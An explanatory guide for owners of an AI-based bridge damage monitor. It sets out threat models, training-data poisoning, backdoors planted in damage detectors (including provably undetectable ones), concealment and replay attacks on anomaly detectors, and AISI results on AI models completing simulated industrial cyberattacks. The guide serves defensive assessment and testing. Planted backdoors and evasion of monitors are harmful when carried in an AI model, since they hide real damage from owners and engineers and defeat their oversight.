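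The calculation fails under deliberate interference because the bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs. The Los Alamos classifier had a bound of 1.25% on ordinary damage, but it missed nearly all of that damage once the researchers altered the curves. Another 3,000 ordinary tests would have tightened the bound without reducing the attack's effect. The owner therefore has to work out who could choose the model's inputs.

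### Where someone could get in

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. Champneys and colleagues propose one for structural health monitoring, in which an attacker can enter through three domains: data acquisition, data storage and the implementation of the model. Tracing a reading's route from the deck to the owner's screen makes these fairly abstract domains concrete.

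Farjad and colleagues describe a realistic data route on the Memorial Bridge in New Hampshire. Sensors feed a data logger in the bridge's control cabin, which sends its files by cable to a Raspberry Pi, which passes results on to a cloud service. The logger uses FTP, an old, unencrypted transfer method, because it doesn't support the secure version. Farjad and colleagues accept this because both devices sit in a locked cabin. The link to the cloud is more secure and uses digital certificates to prove the device's identity. The cloud service can also send new software and new models back to the bridge. Suppose the road-bridge owner has bought a similar system, with accelerometers and a commercial damage model.

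Data acquisition covers the sensors and everything that records them. Champneys and colleagues list impostor sensors, false signals fed to real sensors, and eavesdropping as threats. On the bridge, someone with a ladder and a spanner could loosen an accelerometer, move it along the deck or put a rubber pad under it. Someone with a key to the cabin could mount a more effective attack by plugging a small computer into the cable and sending the Raspberry Pi last spring's files. The cable's security therefore depends on who holds keys, and more people may hold them than the owner expects.

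For data storage, Champneys and colleagues are mainly concerned about theft. An attacker who copies the training data and the model can work out adversarial examples elsewhere, at leisure. The theft doesn't change the model's output. The break-in could be physical or digital, which they consider especially hard to guard against. The owner of this bridge has at least three copies to consider: on the device in the cabin, in the cloud, and on the supplier's computers.

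The implementation domain covers who knows or controls the model itself. Champneys and colleagues mostly consider insiders and outsiders who trick or spy on them. The update channel is another way to attack the bridge's model, since whoever controls the cloud account can replace the model without going near the bridge. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) surveys how general-purpose AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. It traces the same problem further back, through labelling, preprocessing code, software libraries and cloud providers, and warns that one compromise there can hit otherwise unconnected organisations. Damage models are much smaller than the systems in the survey, but a supplier that sends the same update to 50 bridges creates the same kind of shared weakness.

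### What the attacker wants, reaches and knows

Most people with a motive to hide a crack in a bridge would want to put off the consequences of its discovery, not to make the bridge collapse. Examples are a contractor whose repair is failing, a supplier whose product should have detected the crack, and an official who would have to find the money for a closure. Someone who wants a false alarm is more likely to be an outsider, such as an extortionist or a hostile state, whose aim is to close the road or make the owner stop trusting the monitor.

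The attacker's aim also determines how long the interference has to last. Champneys and colleagues point out that a one-time attack, without any trial queries to the model, may suit an attacker who needs only a temporary falsification. The owner can make an attack harder by changing the rule for skipping a visit. If the crew skips a visit because the model reports "undamaged" on the day of the decision, the attacker has to falsify the result only for that day. A rule that requires two clean years would force somebody hiding an existing crack to keep the deception going for that long, with more chances of being caught.

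Researchers usually describe an attacker's access and knowledge as "white-box" or "black-box", but these terms are too coarse for an owner's purposes. Champneys and colleagues define a black-box attacker as someone who can query the model but has no training data, yet the attacker in their experiment had labelled examples. A contractor who reads "resistant to black-box attack" in a supplier's report could reasonably assume either kind of attacker.

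The number of queries matters just as much. Champneys and colleagues note that a realistic black-box attacker has to keep queries to a minimum. Their search used 100 trial alterations, improved over 100 rounds, and they ran it 10 times, so around 100,000 candidate alterations had to be run through the classifier. A model on a bridge that classifies one reading every ten minutes would take almost two years to classify that many, but an attacker with a stolen copy could do it in an afternoon. It is therefore more useful to record whether someone could obtain a copy of the model, or of a similar one from the same supplier, than to record only that an attack would be "black-box".

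A completed threat model for the bridge might look like this. The entries are judgements about an invented bridge, and a real owner would replace them with actual roles and companies.

| Who | Likely aim | What they can reach | What they know | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair contractor with a cabin key | Hide a failing repair | Sensors, logger, cable | The bridge, but not the model | Move a sensor or replay old files |
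| Current or former monitoring staff | Avoid blame, or settle a grievance | All three domains | Passwords, thresholds, who receives alarms | Raise the threshold or redirect the alarm |
| The model's supplier | Sell a weak product, or conceal its failures | Training data, model, updates | Everything about the model | Choose a flattering test |
| Intruder in the supplier's systems | Extortion or disruption across many bridges | Stored models, update channel | Whatever the supplier keeps on file | Send an altered model to every customer |
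| Outsider scanning the internet | Disruption or publicity | Any exposed modem or device | Nothing about the bridge or model | Try the default password, then lock the owner out |
| State-backed group | Disruption at a chosen moment | Possibly all three domains | Whatever it can steal | Enter through an exposed device and copy the files |
| Thief or vandal | Copper, or boredom | Cables and sensors | Nothing | Cut the cable |

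Only the intruder at the supplier and the state-backed group would have much use for an adversarial example. Either could steal the model and then compute one to hide a crack from an engineer who checks the curves.

The supplier's row is difficult to assess because the owner depends on the supplier for most of the information needed to fill in the other rows. A supplier with a mediocre product is probably a more common problem than a malicious one. It can mislead the owner just by leaving the difficult cases out of the test set, without planting a hidden fault in the model.

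### Whether attackers are rare experts

Official reports of attacks in 2025 and 2026 make it hard to argue that few people can attack industrial equipment over the internet. An owner who accepts the top half of the table might still doubt the bottom half, on the grounds that such attackers have little reason to target a road bridge.

The fullest account is the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which five other US agencies signed. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Since at least March 2026, an Iranian-affiliated group has disrupted controllers in water, energy and local government, and the FBI traces some of the internet addresses it used back to January 2025. The controllers were badly configured and reachable from the internet,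 and the attackers connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software.

The attackers' next steps were close to the harm that worries the bridge owner. They copied the controllers' program files, changed or deleted parts of the logic, and falsified the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators. This is effectively a missed detection, and the attackers achieved it without fooling a model. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment's downstream functions and overrode only the instructions that held it within safe limits.

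A cruder wave of attacks followed in July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states within days. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which cut the utilities off from their own equipment, and the effects included lost water pressure and flooding. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reports that the attacks affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone and that the culprit was still unknown. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). One utility can own several systems, so the number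 of utilities may be lower than the headline's 100.

In the July attacks, the most common target in CISA's count was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. In MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, the agency warns that operators, vendors or installers may have fitted such modems without recording them, so that routine security scans miss them. The FBI and EPA add that several victims had similar network set-ups from outside firms, which may let an attacker repeat a successful attack on a firm's other customers. A bridge monitor that a contractor installed, with a modem in the cabin, could easily have both an unrecorded connection and a network set-up similar to those at other sites.

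None of these reports describes an attack on a trained model, and a state-linked group may be skilled even if its methods are simple. The damage has also been modest so far. Minnesota officials said that drinking water stayed safe. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, testified that Iranian attacks had historically been localised, with minimal damage to poorly protected sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He did include transportation among the sectors under increasing attack. The evidence supports a high rating for the outsider with a default password, but it gives little basis for estimating how many people would attempt a careful, well-hidden manipulation.

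The skill needed for an attack is also becoming easier to obtain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs them through simulated break-ins. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that one of the test networks, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, the institute's researchers had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and another new model then performed well above that trend.

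AISI notes that the simulated networks had no defenders and that the attacks started after somebody had already got in. These limits matter a lot for a bank, but less for a bridge with an exposed modem, where getting in may take one default password and there is probably no security team watching the cabin. The tests did not cover attacks on damage detectors, though, so they don't show that an AI system could produce a convincing fake vibration record.

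Developers of models like Mythos Preview can monitor their users and ban those who misuse them. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the tests, and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, then stalled. If the gap held, open models would match the April 2026 generation, which includes Mythos Preview, between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results can't predict whether they will.

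For the owner, this mostly affects the "what they know" column. Thapa and colleagues argue that lists of attackers are useful for setting priorities but overlook how AI changes what each attacker can do. An outsider who knows nothing about vibration analysis today may have a capable AI assistant next year, so the table needs a date. As things stand, the bridge owner should expect somebody to try the modem's password during the monitor's working life. A skilled attempt to hide a crack is less likely, but the owner shouldn't rule it out just because it would take an expert.

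## Checking the training data and any model bought in

Several of the people in the bridge's threat model could do damage before anyone switches the monitor on. A supplier, an intruder in the supplier's systems or a careless technician can spoil the data that the model learns from, so the owner needs to know which recordings went into the model, who labelled them, and who has handled the finished file.

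### From the sensor to the model file

In a plant, training data can pass through a historian (the database that stores process readings), exported files, engineers' workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic clean-up software. Ozbek and colleagues note that a fault at any of these stages can contaminate the final data set. The bridge's data takes a shorter route, but the same kinds of fault can occur.

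| Stage | Possible error | Possible interference | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and logger | A loose accelerometer records the wrong movement | Someone moves or muffles the sensor | Dated photographs, calibration and maintenance logs |
| Stored recordings | A wrong clock or bad merge puts readings in the wrong month | Someone edits or replaces old files | A digital fingerprint of each file, taken when the logger writes it |
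| Labels | Readings from a cracked deck carry the label "undamaged" | Someone relabels damage examples | A signed label list that cites an inspection for each entry |
| Feature extraction | A software update changes the scaling | Someone alters selected examples | Code versions, with fingerprints of the input and output files |
| Split into training and test data | Halves of one recording land on both sides | The supplier keeps hard cases out of the test | A list of which recording went where, fixed before training |
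| Trained model | An engineer installs an old version | Someone swaps the file or plants a backdoor | A training log, and a signature that the device checks at installation |

Labels deserve the closest scrutiny. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a preprint on software that identifies vehicles by their sound, rates the files that hold labels, feature lists and the training–test split as highly exposed to relabelling. The same seems true of vibration data, because changing a label in a spreadsheet takes less skill than faking a convincing recording.

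Labels assigned in good faith can also be wrong, because a bridge's condition is checked only at inspections. Suppose a crew finds a crack in June, two years after its previous inspection. Every reading in between may be labeled "undamaged", although the crack could have started at any time in those two years. The safest course is to leave the whole period out of the training data. An owner who has the labels but not the inspection records can't tell which readings to drop.

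### When attack readings count as normal

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured how this kind of mistake affects process anomaly detectors. Their SWaT data held 449,919 readings with 44 values each, and about 12% of the readings came from attacks. They trained eleven detectors on clean normal data, then retrained them after contaminating that data in one of three ways. The first added attack readings at random, as a careless merge of files might. The second added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. The third instead added a little random noise to some of the normal readings.

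The experiments tested each kind of contamination at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the size of the normal training data, with three random seeds, for 396 contaminated runs in all. In a year of ten-minute readings from the bridge, 1% would be less than four days' worth.

| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Attack readings missed, clean | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a run of 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
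| Local outlier factor | How sparse the reading's neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
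| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error in rebuilding a reading from a few main patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram method | Rarity of each value on its own | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based method | Distance from groups of normal readings | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random cuts separate the reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

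The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that works on sequences, was the best detector on clean data. Adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data to the training data cut its F1 score from 0.881 to 0.440. The same amount lowered the scores of the three detectors that depend on nearby training readings to between 0.305 and 0.398.

The nearest-neighbour detector gives a reading a high score when the fifth-nearest training reading is far away. If the training data contain attack readings, a later attack of the same kind has close neighbours, so its score is low and no alarm sounds. PCA instead finds the main patterns in how all the sensors rise and fall together, keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the variation, and rebuilds each reading from those. A few thousand stray readings among more than a quarter of a million barely shift these patterns.

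The readings closest to the average did less harm than random ones at low levels, but at 10% they also badly damaged some of the detectors that rely on neighbours or distances. Noise had almost no effect on any detector, but the study tested only one size of noise, about 15% of each sensor's usual spread, so this result is little help in predicting the effect of a gauge that drifts steadily in one direction.

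Stability alone isn't a reason to buy a detector. The isolation forest performed no worse under contamination, but it was already missing 42% of the attack readings.

### Choosing between the best model and the steadiest

An owner choosing between the LSTM autoencoder and PCA has to weigh a better score on clean data against a much smaller loss on contaminated data. Let q be the chance that the training data are contaminated, and assume that contamination always does its worst. The expected F1 scores are then

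LSTM autoencoder: 0.881 − 0.442q

PCA: 0.813 − 0.045q

The two expected scores are equal when q = (0.881 − 0.813) / (0.442 − 0.045), which is about 0.17. If the probability of contamination is above about 17%, PCA has the higher expected score.

The calculation is useful mainly because the owner has to estimate q to do it, but it shouldn't decide the purchase. On clean data, PCA missed 31% of attack readings and the LSTM autoencoder missed 20%, so an owner who cares most about missed detections would need a higher q before switching to PCA. The comparison also leaves out the other nine detectors. With the same worst-case figures, the plain autoencoder beats both models when q is between about 10% and 21%, a range that includes the supposed crossover.

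The figures may not carry over to another plant, because the study used one data set and tuned its detectors unequally. It tried hundreds of settings for each neural network and chose among them partly by how well the network held up under one kind of contamination, but it left most of the older methods at or near their defaults. The LSTM autoencoder also had a different split of the data, and its scores apply to runs of readings instead of single ones.

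For the other ten detectors, the random split could put neighbouring moments of the same attack in both the contaminated training data and the test data. A detector may therefore have been trained on almost the same readings that it later missed. A new attack unlike the one in the archive might still raise an alarm, so the losses could be smaller in practice.

PCA might do worse than it did here against an attacker trying to defeat it. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their contamination against any detector, and they cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

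The most important limit is that after each contaminated training run, the researchers reset the alarm threshold using clean, labelled validation data. If a bad merge puts attack readings into a real archive, they will probably be in the validation data too, and then the threshold will also be wrong. But an owner who did have a clean labelled set would have noticed most of these failures in advance, because a detector that scores 0.44 on it is not fit to install.

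An owner can roughly estimate how contaminated an archive is by checking a random sample of it against the maintenance and inspection records. The 3/n rule for a test without failures also applies here. If 300 randomly chosen moments all agree with the records, the share of wrong labels is probably below 1%. But 1% was enough to ruin four of the detectors, and the check can't find damage that the inspection records missed.

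### How accuracy hides a complete failure

A buyer who asks only for overall accuracy may not notice that a model has stopped detecting damage. Let β be the share of test cases with damage, a the model's accuracy on undamaged cases, and r its recall on damaged ones. Then

accuracy = (1 − β) · a + β · r

If poisoning reduces r to zero and leaves a unchanged, accuracy falls by β · r, which is at most β. When damage is 1% of cases, missing all of it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

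If 100 of 10,000 test cases have damage, a model that is right 99% of the time on both damaged and undamaged cases has an accuracy of 99%. If poisoning then makes it miss every damaged case, its accuracy is still about 98%. A program that always prints "undamaged", with no sensors connected, would also score 99%.

Dahme gives an example using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, of which about 84% were cars and under 3% were trucks. He assumed that an attacker could write to the training files, and changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car". The resulting model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

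The experiment is small and has some odd features. He describes the 48 changed labels as 0.5% of the data, but they were roughly a quarter of the 182 or so truck labels in the training set. His 2% test supposedly changed 192 truck labels, which is more than there were. He ran each test with three seeds. A model that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%. Strangely, accuracy didn't fall at all. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing them should have cost about 2.5 points, so perhaps it was never good at recognising trucks.

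None of this affects the bound, which follows from arithmetic alone. The low number of trucks is also realistic in one respect, because damage examples are just as scarce. If a bridge supplier has 40 damage examples, ten wrong labels spoil a quarter of the examples the model learns about damage from.

### Backdoors in damage detectors

Recall on each class would have exposed the missing trucks, but it would not expose a backdoor.

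CEA-List's *SHM* (June 2026) describes the example closest to the bridge, a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors and a neural network that estimated the position and size of defects. The attacker could influence training and used an object placed on the plate as the trigger. The model failed to report real defects in more than 80% of physical trials with the object in place, and behaved normally without it. Digital triggers, added to the data by computer, worked more than 90% of the time.

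No full paper on the work appears to be public, and CEA-List says a conference submission is still to come. Its account doesn't give the number of trials or the positions of the object. Earlier slides by the team, *Deceiving Defect Detection*, suggest that both matter. In September 2025 the attack counted as a success if the estimated radius of a defect fell below 1 millimetre, a size nobody would repair, and only 51.8% of physical trials succeeded. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one blocked the other. The team had 1,810 simulated examples and 272 experimental ones.

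The slides also show that the model with the physical backdoor was less accurate on clean data. Its average error in estimated radius was 2.06 millimetres, compared with 1.51 for the model without a backdoor. This difference might have alerted a buyer who could compare the two, but a buyer would have only the higher figure and might take it for the product's normal performance.

CEA-List calls the demonstration the first of its kind in the world. That may be true of SHM, but physical triggers are older. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects to trigger backdoors in face recognition, and four leading defences failed to stop them. *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems* (Huo and colleagues, 2025) had also hidden real cracks from a model that checks laser welds. Its trigger, a lighting effect common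 in welding, worked in over 90% of test cases, though this was a laboratory study without peer review.

Studies of other machines have found similar results. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) studied a model that several parties train together without sharing their data. A backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time on average, while the error on clean data was 16.86, compared with 16.59 for a model without the backdoor. That difference is within the normal variation between runs. Bridge owners who pool their scarce damage data would face a similar risk from any member. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted a physically triggered backdoor in controllers by poisoning operating data. The evidence from power networks is weaker. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh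 (2026) used simulated data and poisoned at least 10% of it, and the F1 score on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

In every study of monitoring models, the attacker had access to the training process or its data. For the bridge, such an attacker would be the supplier, a member of its staff, one of its data sources or an intruder in its systems. A passer-by who put an object on the deck could only set off a backdoor that already existed.

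### Inspecting a model that somebody else trained

If the supplier won't share its training data, the owner could have a specialist search the model itself for signs of tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main ways to do this. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers inside the model. It is quick and works best on small models, and damage detectors tend to be small. But it also works best with a reference set of comparable models, both clean and tampered, which probably nobody has for this type of bridge. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that changes its answers. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme, but it needs much more computing.

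Methods that worked on one kind of data often needed a lot of extra work before they worked on another. A scanner's good record on photographs therefore doesn't show that it will work on vibration data. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models had picked up from the training data without anyone planting them. A suspicious result therefore doesn't prove that the supplier did anything wrong, but an attacker can exploit natural trojans too.

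An owner who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it safely. CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, the report of the EU project behind the metal-plate experiment, states that the poisoned model detected defects correctly again after defensive retraining. But the team had planted that backdoor itself and knew the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* treats complete removal as an unsolved problem. An owner who finds a backdoor should therefore reject the model rather than accept a repaired one.

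A model may also contain a backdoor that no inspection can find. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that one earlier proof of this covered only networks with a single layer and random weights, and that another relied on a form of encryption too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a large class of deep networks. It shows that whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that leaves it statistically almost the same as an honestly trained model, even to an examiner who has every weight. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. In a damage detector, a badly cracked deck could then get nearly the same score as a sound one.

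The experiments are preliminary, and a dishonest supplier has easier ways to deceive a buyer, such as a flattering test. Still, the proof is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee. If the model is small, the owner can avoid much of the problem by paying an independent engineer to retrain it from checked data and code, then installing that version. The cost should be modest for a model like the 16-node network used on the Los Alamos frame. Retraining doesn't protect against poisoned data, which would produce a poisoned model again.

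### What each control catches and misses

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partners in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends keeping a provenance record, a log of where data came from and every change since. The log should be append-only, so that people can add entries but not quietly rewrite old ones. On the bridge, it would show that a batch of "undamaged" recordings came from another structure, or that somebody had replaced last March's files. In its discussion of content credentials, the guidance notes that provenance information alone doesn't show that the content is true. For example, a log could correctly record that a reading came from accelerometer 4 without showing that the sensor had come loose from its bracket.

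Signed data have the same weakness. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing one label changes the fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a person or device. NSA advises signing the original data and having each person who revises them sign the revision. Dahme calls such cryptographic checks the only reliable defence. They are very good at catching changes made after signing, but someone entitled to sign can still sign a false label, deliberately or by mistake. If the files are first signed when the supplier receives them, no signature protects them on the way from the bridge.

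An owner should refuse to buy a model without results per class, which take almost no effort to produce. The supplier should give the number of cases and the number missed for each type of damage, because a single figure for "damage" can hide a complete failure on bearings, just as overall accuracy can hide a failure on damage. These results still depend on the test labels. If somebody relabelled the damage examples before the supplier divided the data, the test set will contain the same false labels, and the model's answers will be counted as correct when they repeat them.

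The remedy is a protected reference set of recordings from structures in known condition, which the owner or an independent examiner keeps from the supplier. A fairly small set can reveal a gross failure. The angle-based detector in the SWaT study missed about 20% of attack readings when trained on clean data and over 70% in the worst case of contamination. At those rates, an examiner testing 30 independent cases of damage would expect about six misses from the clean version and more than 20 from the contaminated one. Detecting a subtler effect on the model would take far more cases. Recordings of healthy structures can come from the weeks after a thorough inspection, but the examiner will mostly have to borrow recordings of damaged ones, as developers do for training.

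A reference set also loses its value if the supplier learns too much about it. After enough rounds of being told which cases the model missed and trying again, the supplier will have tuned the model to the set. A backdoored model will pass unless its trigger happens to appear in one of the recordings.

That leaves evidence from the supplier. NSA suggests that buyers strongly consider requiring formal certification that data and models are free from known compromised data. This is a fairly weak promise, because a supplier that has never looked for compromised data can honestly say it knows of none. A more useful contract would require the supplier to name everyone who provided data or a starting model, show how it checked the labels, and keep the signed training data for as long as the monitor is in use. It would also let an independent examiner see all of this in confidence and rerun the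 training. The supplier has to provide the same evidence for every retrained model before it replaces the approved one.

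## Testing the model against manipulated sensor readings

A model trained on clean data, with no backdoor, can still miss damage if somebody changes the readings before they reach it. The repair contractor with a cabin key could do this without touching the model. To measure how much damage the model would then miss, the bridge owner can hire an independent tester to alter recordings of known damage and run them through a copy of the model, isolated from the live system. The most useful result is a curve of recall against the number of sensors the tester controls.

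### Four sensors out of 82

The founding study for industrial plants is *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* by Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020). They ran an autoencoder-based detector, which two of them had earlier built for water networks, on data from Water Distribution (WADI), a testbed in Singapore with real tanks and pumps. They trained the detector on 14 days of normal operation and tested it on two more days that included 15 attacks on the physical process.

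The detector read 82 sensors every second. Before any attempt to disguise the readings, it flagged 68% of the moments under attack and about 1% of the normal ones. The researchers then tried to hide the attacks in three ways. One was to replay readings from the same hour on an earlier, normal day. Another was to train a neural network on normal recordings and use it to make abnormal readings look normal. The third used a copy of the detector to check each alteration. Recall changed as follows:

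| Sensors altered, of 82 | Replay of old readings | Normal recordings only | Copy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The tester, who had a copy of the detector and could alter only four sensors, cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. For each attack, the researchers chose the four sensors that mattered most when the tester could alter all of them, so someone with access to four others would probably reduce recall less. In a more realistic test, the tester could alter only the sensors wired to one of the plant's controllers, and recall still fell to 0.12 with a copy of the detector and 0.36 without one.

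The figures are also calculated over moments rather than attacks. An operator needs only one alarm to start looking, so a recall of 0.12 doesn't mean that 88% of the attacks went unnoticed. The study's live trial on the testbed gives a better indication of how many would. The detector detected four of five manipulations of the equipment when the sensor readings were genuine, and none when the researchers altered the readings to hide them. But the researchers could alter the readings of all 62 sensors in use, and five manipulations is a very small sample.

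### Why replaying some of the sensors raises alarms

The model detected more of the attacks when the researchers disguised them by replaying old recordings from 30 of the 82 sensors, with recall rising to 0.89. This is surprising because every value in an old recording is genuine, which should make replay hard to detect.

The reason is that the sensors all measure one physical process, and the physics ties their readings together. Take a tank with a floor area A. Over a short time Δt, its water level changes by

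ΔL = (inflow − outflow) · Δt / A

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres. Yesterday, 2 cubic metres of water a minute flowed in and 1 flowed out, so the level rose by 10 centimetres a minute. Today an attacker has stopped the inlet pump, and the level is falling by 10 centimetres a minute. If the tester replays only yesterday's level, the detector receives a rising level with no inflow, and the change in level differs by 20 centimetres a minute from what the flows imply. If the tester replays the level and both flows, the readings satisfy the equation relating level to flow, as they did yesterday. The detector learns this equation from normal data, so nobody has to program it in.

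A rough count explains why recall rises and then falls. If the tester replays k of n sensors, k(n − k) pairs consist of one old reading and one live one. With 82 sensors, there are 312 such pairs when k is 4, 1,681 when k is 41, and none when k is 82. Most pairs in a real plant hardly depend on each other, so the count gives only the general pattern. Replaying very few sensors creates few conflicts and also removes some of the strongest evidence of the attack, which is probably why recall fell to 0.44 with four sensors.

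An owner shouldn't count on physical correlations to defeat replay. Erba and colleagues say replay performs badly unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings, but their results only partly support this. On WADI, replay raised recall above its starting point only when the attacker controlled between about 15 and 60 sensors. Their other data set, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, fits the claim better, but even there, replaying the sensors of a single controller cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

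The bridge is worse off than the plant in this respect because its accelerometers all feed one data logger, and anyone who replaces the logger's files replaces every reading at once. Replaying old readings from only one accelerometer would produce an obvious mismatch with its neighbours, which respond to the same lorries, so the test has to include the case where the tester controls all the readings.

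### The test, step by step

1. Fix the model, the alarm threshold and the damage recordings, then measure recall and false alarms on unaltered data.
2. Decide which sensors the tester may alter, and by how much.
3. Throw out any altered record that the real equipment could not have produced.
4. Run the test at several levels of knowledge.
5. Tell the tester about every protection and let them start again.
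6. Report recall against the number of sensors altered.

Fixing the threshold in advance stops the supplier from lowering it after seeing the altered readings. A lower threshold would raise recall again but cause more false alarms, and the figures from before and after the alteration would no longer be comparable. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) fixed the threshold, the sets of sensors and the sizes of alteration before they opened the test data, which they used once. Their recordings came from a laboratory hydraulic rig, where four models assess the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a pressure store), and a separate detector checks for corrupted readings.

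An owner comparing two products also needs to set their thresholds so that both raise false alarms at the same rate, because a model with a very sensitive threshold will detect more manipulated readings but flag more genuine ones too. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Melbourne's pedestrian counters, set each detector's threshold separately so that all of them had the same false alarm rate.

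The tester should start with the groups of sensors that the threat model identifies, such as all those on one cable or all those that send data through one gateway. Those groups are realistic, but wiring changes over a bridge's life, so the tester should also look for the worst group of each size. The tester can try all 220 groups of three in a set of 12 accelerometers, but with 82 sensors there are about 1.7 million groups of four.

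For larger systems, Chebolu and colleagues propose a score that ranks the groups before any full test:

Γ = smallest possible (change in the detector's evidence) / (change in the condition estimate)

A group with Γ near zero is dangerous because a tester who controls it can shift the estimate while the detector registers almost no change. In the first ten checks, this ranking found a median of four real failures, while random order found none. A simpler ranking, by how strongly each group affects the estimate, also found four. After 100 checks, random order had found 13 failures, compared with 15 for the ranking, so the ranking helps mainly when the owner can run only a few checks.

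How far a tester may alter the bridge's sensor readings should depend on whether an engineer regularly looks at the curves. Researchers who attack image classifiers keep their changes small because a person may look at the picture. Nobody looks at the raw numbers from 82 sensors, so Erba and colleagues let the tester with a copy of the detector set a reading anywhere in that sensor's normal range.

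The plausibility rule makes a failure believable. A pump is on or off, so a status of 0.5 is impossible, and a pump that is off can't report a speed. On the hydraulic rig, the tester could only rescale and shift a channel's original record:

y′ = (1 + a) · y + b

The researchers then recalculated the mean, minimum and other summary features from y′. Editing those features directly could give a minimum above the mean, which no sensor could produce. For the bridge, the tester should alter the acceleration record and recompute the frequency response function. The attacks on the Los Alamos frame and on motor bearings did not include this step.

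The rule can also be too restrictive. Rescaling and shifting describe a tampered sensor fairly well, but someone who controls the logger's files can write almost any record. The limits should match the attacker the test is meant to represent.

The test is toughest when the tester has full knowledge of the model, and the owner then doesn't have to guess what a former employee kept. Raff and colleagues would object that few real attackers know that much, which is a good reason to run weaker versions too. But partial knowledge is often enough for an effective attack. When the tester on the hydraulic rig worked from substitute models of the same design, the alterations kept between about 37% and all of their median effect on the real ones. Alterations made with substitutes of a different design kept 57%. On WADI, the tester without a copy of the detector needed surprisingly little data. With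 control of every sensor, they cut recall to 0.31 using all the normal recordings and to 0.24 using a random tenth of them.

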